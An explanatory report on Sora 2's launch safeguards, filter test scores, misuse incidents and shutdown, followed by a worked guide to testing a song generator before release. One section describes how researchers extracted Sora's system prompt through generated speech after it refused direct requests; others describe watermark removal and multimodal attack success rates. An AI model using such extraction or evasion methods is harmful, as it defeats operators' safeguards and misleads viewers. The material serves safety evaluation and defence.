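OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with filters on the prompt and the finished video, and with a consent system for people's faces and voices. The same day, it published a system card, a developer's account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. Within six weeks, the American campaign group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw the product. In the card, OpenAI had published measurements for some of the problems behind that demand and named others without publishing measurements, but it had not mentioned copyright.

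### Safeguards at launch

In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI named four areas of risk: harmful content such as violence and sexual material, misuse of likeness and deception, child safety, and the safety of teenage users. Classifiers first checked the text and images in a request. If Sora generated a video, further checks covered its frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. OpenAI also trained a model that used both images and text to check the video against its content policies.

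The scene description could help detect harm that no single frame shows. A description of the shoplifting clip in the previous section might mention that the woman leaves without paying, which a text classifier could then flag. OpenAI did not publish results for clips of this kind.

At launch, OpenAI also did not let users upload videos or realistic pictures of people, and it did not support text requests for public figures. As an exception, people could let Sora capture their own face and voice through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. The owner of a character decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. Owners could also see every video that featured their character, including other users' unpublished drafts, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

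OpenAI relied partly on marks of origin to counter deception, since a classifier often cannot tell whether a realistic clip will mislead anyone. Each video carried a visible moving watermark and metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. OpenAI also had internal tools for tracing a suspicious video or audio recording back to Sora. The system card listed these measures for OpenAI's own products, not for services that other companies built on the model.

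### What the test scores mean

OpenAI used external testers for red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The testers tried to obtain sexual, violent and extremist videos, among others, and looked for ways around the rules on likeness and uploads. OpenAI then ran thousands of prompts from this work through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to carry out every request, and measured how well the filters sorted the results.

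This design avoids a weakness of SafeGen-Bench, where a model could look safe because it had failed to do what the user asked. OpenAI reported the share of unsafe content that the filters blocked ("not_unsafe") and the share of harmless content that they let through ("not_overrefuse").

| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
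| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The filters missed 4.9% of unsafe violent content, the highest rate in the table. For self-harm, they missed only 0.3% of unsafe content but wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless content in that category, also the highest rate in the table. A cautious threshold usually has this effect. The two rows on sexual content don't fit this pattern, because the filters did better on both measures when the content used a real person's likeness. OpenAI applied extra classifiers to videos of real people, which may explain the difference, or those examples may have been easier to classify.

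The unsafe prompts came from people who were trying to defeat the filters, so the filters would probably fail less often for ordinary users. But a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt at a violent video had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed slightly more than half the time.

Over-refusal affects far more people. If users made a million videos and 1% of them broke the rules on violence, the filters would stop 9,510 of those 10,000 videos at the published rates, along with 29,700 harmless ones. Fewer harmless videos would be stopped in practice if OpenAI chose harmless test examples that came close to breaking the rules, but it did not describe the examples.

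OpenAI gave no confidence intervals and no sample sizes for the separate categories, but the percentages imply minimum sample sizes. If the scores are simple proportions, 99.70% for self-harm requires at least 328 unsafe examples, and 95.10% for violence requires at least 102. With only 102 examples, the true rate for violence could be from about 89% to 98% at the 95% confidence level, and most of the differences between categories could be due to chance. With 1,000 examples, the range would shrink to about 94% to 96%.

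The table also combines text requests, uploaded images and cameos, so the average could hide poor results for one kind of input. It does not separate sound from visuals or show how much the prompt filter caught before generation. OpenAI discussed misleading news videos and its block on public figures in the card but published no rate for either. It also published no test of whether Sora 2 reproduced footage or songs from its training data.

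### What OpenAI had published about the first Sora

OpenAI had given more detail about its tests of the first Sora in December 2024. Testers in nine countries had worked on that model since September 2024 and tried more than 15,000 generations. Some types of scene setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added new safeguards. Testers also found that users could turn harmless uploads into prohibited videos with Sora's editing tools. By building on their most worrying results, testers reached material that no single prompt had produced. Seedance's extension feature carries the same risk. For Sora 2, OpenAI did not publish the number of testers or videos, or describe individual weaknesses.

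The earlier card also gives sample sizes, which let readers check the results. OpenAI tested a classifier for detecting realistic children on 4,974 images. The classifier flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children, or 97.9%. It also flagged 323 of the 1,050 images of cartoon or other fictitious children, which OpenAI's policy allowed, and these made up most of its 366 false alarms.

Judging by the counts, OpenAI also seems to have swapped the accuracy figures it lists for realistic adults (99.28%) and fictitious adults (97.37%). If so, the classifier mistook about 2.6% of realistic adults for children, not 0.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the Sora 2 scores in this way.

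In OpenAI's nudity test, the prompt checks stopped 97.25% of about 200 violating samples, and the output checks raised the total to 97.59%. Only five or six samples reached the output checks, which caught about one of them, so the test shows that the prompt checks worked but provides almost no evidence about the output checks. A single combined score, like those for Sora 2, would not show how few samples tested the output checks.

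The first Sora also had a filter for deceptive election videos. On about 500 synthetic prompts, it caught 98.23% of the deceptive ones, and 11.2% of its alarms were false. A language model examined uploads, text and outputs together to detect harmful combinations. The SafeGen-Bench researchers later argued for this kind of joint check, but OpenAI did not report how well its own worked on combinations.

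### Copyrighted characters

Within days of Sora 2's release, users had made videos of Pikachu, Mario and SpongeBob SquarePants, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. OpenAI had not named copyright as a risk in the system card.

OpenAI had clearly considered the imitation of brands and artists before it released Sora 2. The first Sora rewrote prompts to replace branded objects with generic descriptions and to avoid the styles of living artists. In its launch announcement for Sora 2, OpenAI said it would block music that imitated living artists or existing works. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Cartoon Brew that the company had spent a lot of time before launch discussing how people would use Sora.

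The characters appeared largely because OpenAI's policy let Sora use studios' work unless the studios opted out. A filter that followed this policy perfectly would still have allowed SpongeBob until his owner objected. The tests in the card measured how well filters enforced OpenAI's rules, so they could not have revealed a problem with the rules themselves. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, predicted in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright.

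Altman changed course on 3 October, three days after the release. He promised rights holders more detailed control, including the ability to block their characters, and a share of revenue if they allowed their characters to be used (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app*, 2025). The new system would resemble the opt-in rules for people's likenesses.

Japan's Content Overseas Distribution Association asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work, according to PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch*. OpenAI replied in November that it had set up guardrails to keep well-known characters out of videos unless their owners agreed, which addressed the complaint about outputs but not the one about training. In a later headline on its *Sora* page, 404 Media described those guardrails as "falling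 for the oldest trick in the book" and blamed the training data. That explanation is plausible, since a filter does not remove a character from the model.

Disney instead agreed in December to a three-year deal to license more than 200 of its characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezactivează generatorul video cu inteligență artificială*.

### Real people, living and dead

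OpenAI had named misuse of likeness in the card and promised to block videos of real people who had not opted in. But it allowed videos of "historical figures", which in practice included people who had died recently enough to have living children. The card does not mention this exception. Zelda Williams asked users to stop sending her videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice King supported her, according to EnterpriseAM. As with copyright, much of the trouble came from what OpenAI had chosen to allow.

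On 16 October, OpenAI and King's family announced that Sora would stop "disrespectful depictions" of him while the company improved its safeguards. On 20 October, OpenAI reached a second agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. Cranston's case was a more direct failure of the promised safeguard because he was alive and had not consented.

The block on public figures also worked inconsistently. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found that Sora refused prompts naming the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. When testers described him instead, it produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same request failed on later days and from several accounts, and similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk never worked. OpenAI may have closed the gap in the meantime,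 or the filter may have handled identical prompts inconsistently.

### False news and removable watermarks

In its main test, NewsGuard prompted Sora 2 with 20 false claims that had recently spread online. Sora 2 produced convincing videos for 16 of them (80%), 11 on the first attempt and five after testers reworded the prompt up to two times. Most of the 16 videos looked like news broadcasts.

With only 20 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The result does not contradict the scores in the card, which cover prohibited political persuasion but not false news in general. Many of the requests described events that could appear in a legitimate drama, such as an official destroying ballots. OpenAI had warned that deception depends on context and that classifiers would miss some of it. It presented marks showing a video's origin as the further safeguard.

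Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora 2's watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, though the tool left some blurring where the mark had been. In 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* (2025), a researcher named Tobac demonstrated the danger with realistic unmarked videos, including one of a child begging their parents for bail money. Hany Farid, a co-author of the voice-clone study described earlier, told the same outlet that Sora 2 was one of many such models and not uniquely dangerous.

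Some Sora videos apparently fooled many users even with the watermark intact. NewsGuard found three that seemed to show police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters, and they drew millions of views. OpenAI pointed to its metadata and internal search tools, which can help the company trace a video but do little for someone who sees it in a social media feed.

### Violence and harassment against women

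In early November, 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* reported that accounts on X and TikTok were posting such clips. One X account had published dozens since mid-October, mostly showing a "teenage girl". OpenAI had named violence as a risk, and the filters had missed more in that category than in any other.

The published miss rate could account for these videos. If 4.9% of attempts got through, someone would need about 1,000 attempts to collect 50 clips, and far fewer if one wording worked reliably. Or the filters may have been worse at catching this kind of violence than the examples in OpenAI's test. A strangulation video may show no blood or weapon, and a few sampled frames might look less violent than the whole clip. The card gives only one score for violence and gore, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right. Stricter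 rules for Sora's own feed would not have helped, because the accounts posted the clips elsewhere.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a woman who had created a cameo and found that a stranger had used her likeness in a video where she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only similar videos of women, which she recognised as fetish content. OpenAI's filters for real people checked for nudity, suggestive material, graphic violence and fraud, and a video of a clothed pregnant woman contains none of these. Blocking all videos that show pregnancy would also affect expectant parents.

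The woman had allowed strangers to use her likeness but had not agreed to this use. Willison doubts that any classifier could recognise every fetish, and advises people to consider this before letting strangers use their image. OpenAI had identified likeness misuse in the card and offered consent as the remedy, but permission to use a face did not separate the uses a person would accept from those she would not. The owner of the likeness could delete such a video, but only after it had been made and she had found it.

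### Public Citizen's demand

Public Citizen listed most of these incidents in a letter of 10 November, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), and asked OpenAI to suspend public access indefinitely. It also asked for a transparent process before any new release, with "guarantees" against serious social harm. It sent copies to committees in both houses of Congress and to the Federal Trade Commission.

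The letter relies mainly on press reports and NewsGuard's test. Its claim that OpenAI's safeguards did not exist in practice goes too far, since Sora 2 refused several of NewsGuard's prompts. No test could provide guarantees, even with far larger samples than OpenAI's. The letter's complaint about the order in which OpenAI acted is better founded. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after protests from estates and the actors' union, as Fortune (2025) noted, and it rewrote its copyright policy after the videos had spread.

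J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, argued that this approach protects people with influence. "That's all well and good if you're famous," Branch said of the agreements, as quoted in Castanet's *Watchdog group Public Citizen demands OpenAI withdraw AI video app Sora*. The woman in the pregnancy video had no union or studio to negotiate for her. Some of the harm was also foreseeable, because Altman had written in his launch post, *Sora 2*, that he could imagine many ways people might use it for bullying.

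OpenAI argued in its defence that some risks become clear only when people use a product. It had therefore started with invitations and limits on uploads, and it was also hearing from users who found the filters too strict. The app reached a million downloads in five days, which left little time to learn from a small group, although gradual release does uncover problems that a few testers would miss. OpenAI kept the app open after the letter.

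### Hidden instructions in generated speech

In November 2025, Mindgard reported that its researchers had used Sora's generated speech to reconstruct what they describe as a nearly complete copy of its system prompt. Sora refused to disclose the prompt when asked directly, so the researchers tried to obtain it through other forms of output. Text in generated images and video frames soon became distorted, but generated speech was clear enough to transcribe.

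OpenAI had not named this risk in the card. Its filters checked transcripts only for content that broke its policies. A filter could also compare each transcript with the system prompt, which the operator already has. This would catch long passages easily, though short fragments might look like ordinary speech.

Models can also generate plausible but false instructions. Some of Mindgard's attempts with encoded images returned text that looked valid but was wrong. Even a clear recording may therefore contain the wrong words, so testers need to check whether independent attempts produce the same text.

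Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits if companies take such leaks seriously. It acknowledges that the recovered instructions were not harmful in themselves, but warns that someone who knows a system's rules can plan around them. It recommends that companies treat system prompts as secrets and test every type of output.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to keep passwords and other sensitive data out of the system prompt and not to use the prompt as a security control. Users can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by watching what the system refuses. If a bank's chatbot has a transfer limit in its instructions, for example, the bank's ordinary software should enforce it, so that the limit holds whether or not customers know about it.

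OWASP's approach is safer where a developer can follow it, because a rule enforced outside the system prompt still works after the prompt leaks. Mindgard replies that developers often rely on system prompts because the alternatives take a lot of work. Sora 2 had separate filters on its inputs and outputs, which would have limited the damage. More generally, testers learn little from a refusal in text about what the same system will disclose in sound.

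### The safeguards of March 2026

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI updated its account of Sora's protections in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Much of the text, including the promises about music and transcripts, was the same as at launch, and the main changes concerned real people.

| Subject | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real people | Not accepted | Accepted if the user declares that the people shown have consented |
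| Visible watermark | On all videos | On many videos, and always on shared videos made from photographs of people |
| Use of a person's character | The owner chooses who may use it and can set preferences, such as always wearing a fedora | The owner can also limit embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance |
| What users can report | Videos, profiles and comments | Also private messages and characters |

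The new limits on characters are at least partly a response to the fetish videos. They let an owner restrict what others do with a likeness as well as who may use it. However, the strictest version was off by default, and recognising an embarrassing situation remained a problem.

The rule for photographs was weaker than the consent system for characters, because people had to create their own characters, but anyone could declare that a friend in a photograph had agreed. OpenAI tried to compensate by filtering videos made from photographs more strictly than those made with characters, and more strictly still when someone in the photograph looked young. It did not publish scores for the new filters, although uploaded photographs had become one of the most important inputs to test.

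### Why OpenAI closed Sora

There was little time to see whether the new rules worked, because OpenAI announced the next day that it would discontinue Sora. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API, through which other companies' software used the model. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

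In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI gave growing demand for computing power as a reason for the shutdown and said its video researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the number of users fell from about one million to 500,000. With 500,000 users, a million dollars a day is about $2 per user per day.

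The investigation also mentions copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand. But Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, reads it as showing that OpenAI mainly wanted the computing power for its coding and business products, which fits the company's own statement. Public Citizen had asked for the withdrawal, but OpenAI's reasons were apparently commercial.

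The Disney deal ended too, before any of the planned $1 billion was invested. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). Closing the app does not remove copies of its videos from other sites. OpenAI also said it would permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora. This protects their privacy but may make old videos harder to trace if the search tools depend on those records.

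The model itself may return through a film-technology start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, the former Sora research lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI was in talks with the start-up in October 2026. The start-up would be able to customise Sora substantially, though it was unclear whether it would receive the model's parameters. Many of the safeguards in the card were filters and account rules around the model, so the start-up would have to adopt them separately or build its own.

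## How a developer could test a system before release

OpenAI reported scores for Sora 2 without sample sizes and combined the results for different kinds of input. A developer can avoid both problems by planning its tests before running them. Suppose a company wants to release a lyrics-to-song service where users can enter lyrics, describe a style and upload a reference recording. The company controls the model and the filters, so it can run tests that outsiders cannot.

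### Listing the paths and naming the harms

The company starts by listing every way an input can affect the output. The service has three inputs, and the music, voice and words of each song need separate checks, which makes nine pairs of input and feature.

| Input | Music | Voice | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | The tune of a known song | The voice of the singer who made the lyrics famous | Threats or hate speech that the text filter missed |
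| Style description | A copy of a well-known arrangement | An imitation of a singer the user described but did not name | Protected lyrics that the model wrote itself |
| Uploaded recording | An unlicensed cover of the upload | A clone of someone who did not agree | Lyrics copied from the upload |

Descriptions this specific let a tester decide whether a recording has failed. "Copyright risk" would not.

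The list of inputs and outputs should cover the product as well as the model, because the product may accept more. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card for Google's song generator, gives text as the only input. But people using Lyria 3 in the Gemini app could also make tracks from images, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*. A tester using only the card would miss that input. The next version accepts up to ten images and returns the lyrics as text along with the audio, according to Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*.

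Users can also combine inputs. Three inputs allow seven combinations. The company should test lyrics with a style description early, because ACE-Step reproduced more songs when given both.

### Building the test sets

For the pair most likely to cause trouble, lyrics and music, each test song needs four versions of its lyrics: exact, sound-alike, paraphrased and random. Roh and colleagues treat exact lyrics as an upper bound. If the model can't reproduce a song from its real words, failing to reproduce it from altered words is weak evidence of what the alteration did. Paraphrased and random lyrics serve as controls, as in the phonetic study.

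Two changes would make this design more informative than the original experiment. Some sound-alike versions should share almost no words with the real lyrics, so that the effect of sound can be separated from the effect of repeated words. The set should also include loose imitations. The researchers kept only rewrites with high phonetic scores, which suits an attack but makes it hard to tell whether closer imitations reproduce more of the music.

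The company could draw 600 songs at random from its training data, half of them famous and half obscure, and add 200 songs released after it collected the data. The newer songs serve as a control, which the Munich case seems to have lacked. If listeners also recognise the tunes of the newer songs in the output, either the lyrics suggest the melody or the listeners are too quick to report a match.

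With 800 songs and four versions of each, the company needs 3,200 recordings. It should generate the full set twice, once with the filters off to see what the model can reproduce and once with them on to see what users would get. Suppose 40% of sound-alike prompts pass the input filter, the model copies the song in 30% of those cases, and the output filter misses 20% of the copies. Users would then receive a copy from 2.4% of sound-alike prompts (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2). If the output filter stopped working, the figure would rise to 12%.

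Tests of uploads need recordings that the company has permission to use, and voices of volunteers who have agreed to the experiment.

### Judging the recordings

The developer has to judge the generated songs rather than the prompts, because how suspicious a prompt looks doesn't reliably predict whether the output will copy an existing song. A language model's similarity score is too unreliable to be the final test, because scores for the same recordings changed between versions of the phonetic study.

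Listeners can compare melodies better if the words and the voice do not influence them. Software could extract the vocal melody from each generated song and play it on a piano. Three listeners would compare it with four real melodies, also on piano. One would come from the real song under test, and the others would have a similar style and tempo. Each listener would choose the closest melody and then say whether it is the same tune.

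The second question matters because listeners can often pick the original by guessing. If each listener has a one-in-four chance of choosing it, at least two of the three will do so 15.6% of the time. The company could therefore count a recording as a copy only if at least two listeners choose the original and also call it the same tune. This definition misses copied bass lines and arrangements, which would need a separate comparison. For voices, the company could use a blind test like the one proposed for Seedance.

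Listening to all 6,400 recordings would take 320 hours, at one minute per listener for each recording. To save time, the developer could screen the recordings with software and have people judge every flagged recording and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential for estimating how many copies the software misses. If listeners found two copies among 400 unflagged recordings, the software would probably have missed about 25 in every 5,000 unflagged recordings.

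### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The last column of the table shows what each bound would mean for a service with a million generations a day.

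| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The daily figures apply only if every user enters the kind of prompt used in the test. If 2% of requests contained known lyrics, the 1% bound would mean at most 200 copies a day from those requests instead of 10,000.

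Small tests easily miss rare failures. GEMA used 176 identical prompts for one song, which does not establish a failure rate but can illustrate the problem. If a failure occurs once in 176 tries on average, the chance that 100 trials miss it is (175 ÷ 176)¹⁰⁰, or about 57%. A developer would need about 526 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 generations would happen 100 times a day on this service. Finding it before release would take about 30,000 trials for a single kind of prompt, so the company also has to keep checking after release. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random songs a day would find such a failure only about once every ten days, so the company should focus most of its reviews on complaints and on requests that resemble known songs.

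#### Repeated trials of the same song

These calculations assume independent trials, but recordings of the same song are not independent. Suppose the company makes ten recordings of each of 30 songs. If the model either always or never copies a given song, the 300 recordings provide only 30 independent results, and finding no copies leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on the copying rate.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recordings per song and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 recordings are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is 5.3%.

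The company should therefore generate one recording for each of many songs to estimate how widely the model copies. Estimating how easily a persistent user can obtain a particular song requires repeated attempts, because Google warns developers that Lyria can give different results for the same prompt. A sensible compromise would be to generate one recording of every song and 50 of each song in a smaller group, and to report the two sets of results separately.

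Errors in judging also affect the bound. If the listeners and the software together detect only 80% of copies, 300 trials with no detected copies leave an upper bound of about 1.25%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of recordings will flag about three of 300 even if none is a copy, so someone has to check each flagged recording.

### Testing legitimate requests

A service could pass every test described so far by refusing all requests. The *Veo 3 Tech Report*, on Google's video generator, acknowledges that such a service would break no safety rules but would be useless.

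The company could collect 1,000 legitimate requests in ten groups of 100. The groups might include original lyrics on common themes, parodies, hymns and folk songs in the public domain, violent stories in traditional ballads, rap with strong language, and covers for which the user has a licence. Other groups could use languages the filters handle less well. The set should also include original lyrics that happen to share a famous line's rhythm, because a phonetic filter is especially likely to refuse them.

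Suppose the filters refuse 20 of the 1,000 requests, or 2%. The true rate for requests like these could be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The company should publish the results by group, because the overall rate can look acceptable when the rate for one group is high. For example, if 15 of the refusals come from the set's 100 parodies, the service rejects 15% of parodies and hardly anything else.

A system can also fail a request without refusing it. If the rewriter removes the joke from a parody, the user gets a song but not the one they asked for. Testers should therefore check whether the song follows the request.

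### Fixing the release conditions in advance

Before it sees any test results, the company should decide which results would stop the release. The *Generative AI Profile*, published by the American standards agency NIST in July 2024, recommends this too, with minimum thresholds as part of the decision to deploy. The imagined company might choose the following thresholds.

| Test with filters on | Trials | Condition for release |
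|---|---|---|
| Exact lyrics of known songs | 600 | No confirmed copy |
| Sound-alike lyrics of known songs | 600 | No confirmed copy |
| Voice samples uploaded without permission | 300 | No recognisable clone |
| Legitimate requests | 1,000 | At most 2% refused overall and 10% in any group |

Finding no copies in 600 songs puts an upper bound of 0.5% on the true rate. Requiring this result in both lyric tests is strict, because a service with a true rate of 0.1% in each would pass both only about 30% of the time. The company could instead test about 950 songs in each set and allow one copy per set. This gives the same upper bound, but the same service would pass both tests about 57% of the time.

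The company can't keep rerunning the test until the service passes. A service with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of getting through 600 trials without a failure. With five attempts, the chance of doing so at least once is about 22%.

Engineers may also improve the filters only against the test prompts. For Veo, Google addresses this with "assurance evaluations", which a separate team runs on prompts that the developers never see. The team tells the developers only the general findings. The imagined company could reserve half its songs for a similar test.

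A developer need not cancel a whole release because the system fails one condition. If the system fails the voice test, the company can launch it without voice uploads. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a newer Google video model that can change what people say in an existing video, an ability Google withheld while it studied how to offer it safely.

#### Repeating the tests after a change

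A system needs new tests when its developer introduces a new model or prompt rewriter, loosens a filter, or adds a language or a feature that accepts images. A cheaper version of the same model may also behave differently, so it needs tests too. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its tests found no decline in safety in Veo 3.1 Lite compared with Veo 3.1.

If a test finds no increase in failures, the result is more reassuring when the test is larger. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of trials and the new one in 2%. With 300 trials of each, the developer would expect three failures from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The developer would need about 2,300 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce this number, because some of the variation comes from the prompts.

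### Matching songs against a catalogue

Once the service is running, software has to do most of the checking. It can compare each new song with a catalogue, but it must use different methods to match recordings and compositions.

An acoustic fingerprint records the strongest points in a spectrogram and the distances between them in time and frequency. Software can match these patterns against millions of recordings within seconds, even when the audio is noisy or compressed. A new performance has different strong points, though, so a fingerprint usually finds only copies of the original recording. Fingerprinting would probably have missed the songs in the Munich case, in which GEMA sued over compositions.

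A composition matcher must ignore the singer, the instruments, the key and the tempo. A typical one extracts the melody or the notes sounding at each moment, allows for a change of key, and stretches or compresses the sequence to align it with each known song. Newer systems train a neural network to give different versions of a song similar embeddings, then search the catalogue for the nearest ones. They can find covers, but they also wrongly match different songs that share a common chord progression.

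Even an accurate matcher will flag mostly songs that don't infringe if copies are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million songs infringe, and the matcher flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 infringing songs and 9,990 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 infringing songs | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 other songs | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged songs, or 8.7%, infringe. Reviewing one day's flagged songs at two minutes each would take 365 hours. Blocking them all would wrongly refuse almost 10,000 requests a day.

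A 1% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve. If the catalogue contains a million songs and the comparisons are independent, the matcher can produce only about one false match per 100 million comparisons.

A slower second check of the flagged songs could reduce the false flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep about 903 infringing songs and 100 others, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, a familiar chord progression may cause both checks to flag the same song wrongly. The second check also misses some copies that the first caught.

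The company could also generate a new song whenever the matcher flags one. At Suno's old subscription price of two cents a song, replacing all 10,940 flagged songs would cost about $219, and most users with innocent requests would get a different song instead of a refusal. This works less well if the model has strongly memorised the tune, because the replacement may be another copy, so the service should refuse after two or three matches with the same song.

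Google already checks Lyria's output against existing content, according to its *Lyria 3 Pro*. The company conceded in a statement quoted by 9to5Google (2026) that its approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report violations. The March 2026 version of the Lyria 3 card gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for this check, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for Google's service.

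### Changing what the model learns

Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* notes that these rules closely match the problems in the Munich case. But such filters leave memorised songs in the model. The company can try to prevent or remove them by licensing its training data, deleting duplicates, making the model unlearn particular songs or training it with differential privacy.

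#### Licensing

A licence can make training lawful, but the model may still copy the licensed songs, and training on a small licensed collection may increase memorisation. The company also has to know what the licence permits, since permission to train does not necessarily cover a generated song that reproduces someone's chorus.

A developer's right to use its training material can be uncertain. Google says it trained Lyria 3 on material that YouTube and Google had a right to use under their terms of service, partner agreements and the law. Musicians sued over Lyria's training, and Google's main defence was that the musicians had licensed their recordings by uploading them to YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide. Even if a court accepts this, an uploader who performs another person's song may have no right to license the composition.

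#### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses a likely cause of memorisation and takes little compute compared with training. Google did this for Lyria 3 and Veo 3. For Veo, it compared videos by meaning and removed similar clips as well as identical ones, to reduce the risk that outputs would follow particular training items too closely.

Removing identical files from a music collection can still leave many versions of the same song. If the collection contains 150 identical files of a song and 50 different covers and live versions, 51 recordings of the same melody remain. The composition matcher described above could find many of the covers and live versions, so the company can use it before training as well as after generation.

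Copies of protected songs can also re-enter training data through generated music. Roh and colleagues warn that someone could flood public collections with imitations of protected songs, which later models would then learn from. The risk exists even without an attacker, since more than half of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer are AI-generated, including about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to The Next Web. A company that collects new music should check it against known compositions before training on it.

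#### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen a particular item. Engineers usually train the model further to make it less likely to produce that item, while trying to preserve its other abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, and it is useful when the company discovers only after release that a song was in the training data.

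*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that language models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. After the researchers compressed the models to four bits per parameter, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The compression apparently erased many of the small changes that unlearning had made. Song generators may respond differently, but the company should repeat the exact-lyric and sound-alike tests on the compressed version that it sells.

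#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one training item can affect the finished model. For any set of possible models,

P(with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(without the item) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 2, any result is at most about 7.4 times as likely with the item as without it. To achieve this, the training program limits each item's influence on every update and adds random noise.

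Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it released in September 2025 with ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The method protects famous songs poorly because its guarantee weakens with each copy in the training data. For ten copies, the factor of 7.4 becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. VaultGemma's guarantee also applied to sequences of 1,024 tokens. At YuE's rate of 6,000 tokens a minute, that would be about ten seconds of music, so the same guarantee would not protect a whole song.

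For the imagined service, the best first steps seem to be removing duplicate compositions and obtaining licences that cover outputs as well as training. If a problem appears later, unlearning could supplement an output filter. Retraining without a song is the only dependable way to remove it from the model.

### What changes for video

A video generator needs the same plan with more paths, a different judge and a larger budget. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, Multi2AV-Safety, shows why the company should not rely on an average across all inputs. It contains 11,024 harmful requests covering all 11 combinations of two or more inputs from text, images, audio and video. The table gives Seedance 2.0's attack success rate for each combination, counting refusals as failed attacks.

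| Inputs with text | Success rate | Inputs without text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image | 37.4% | Image, audio | 20.9% |
| Text, audio | 52.6% | Image, video | 18.0% |
| Text, video | 41.9% | Audio, video | 15.0% |
| Text, image, audio | 48.6% | Image, audio, video | 5.5% |
| Text, image, video | 48.3% | | |
| Text, audio, video | 65.9% | | |
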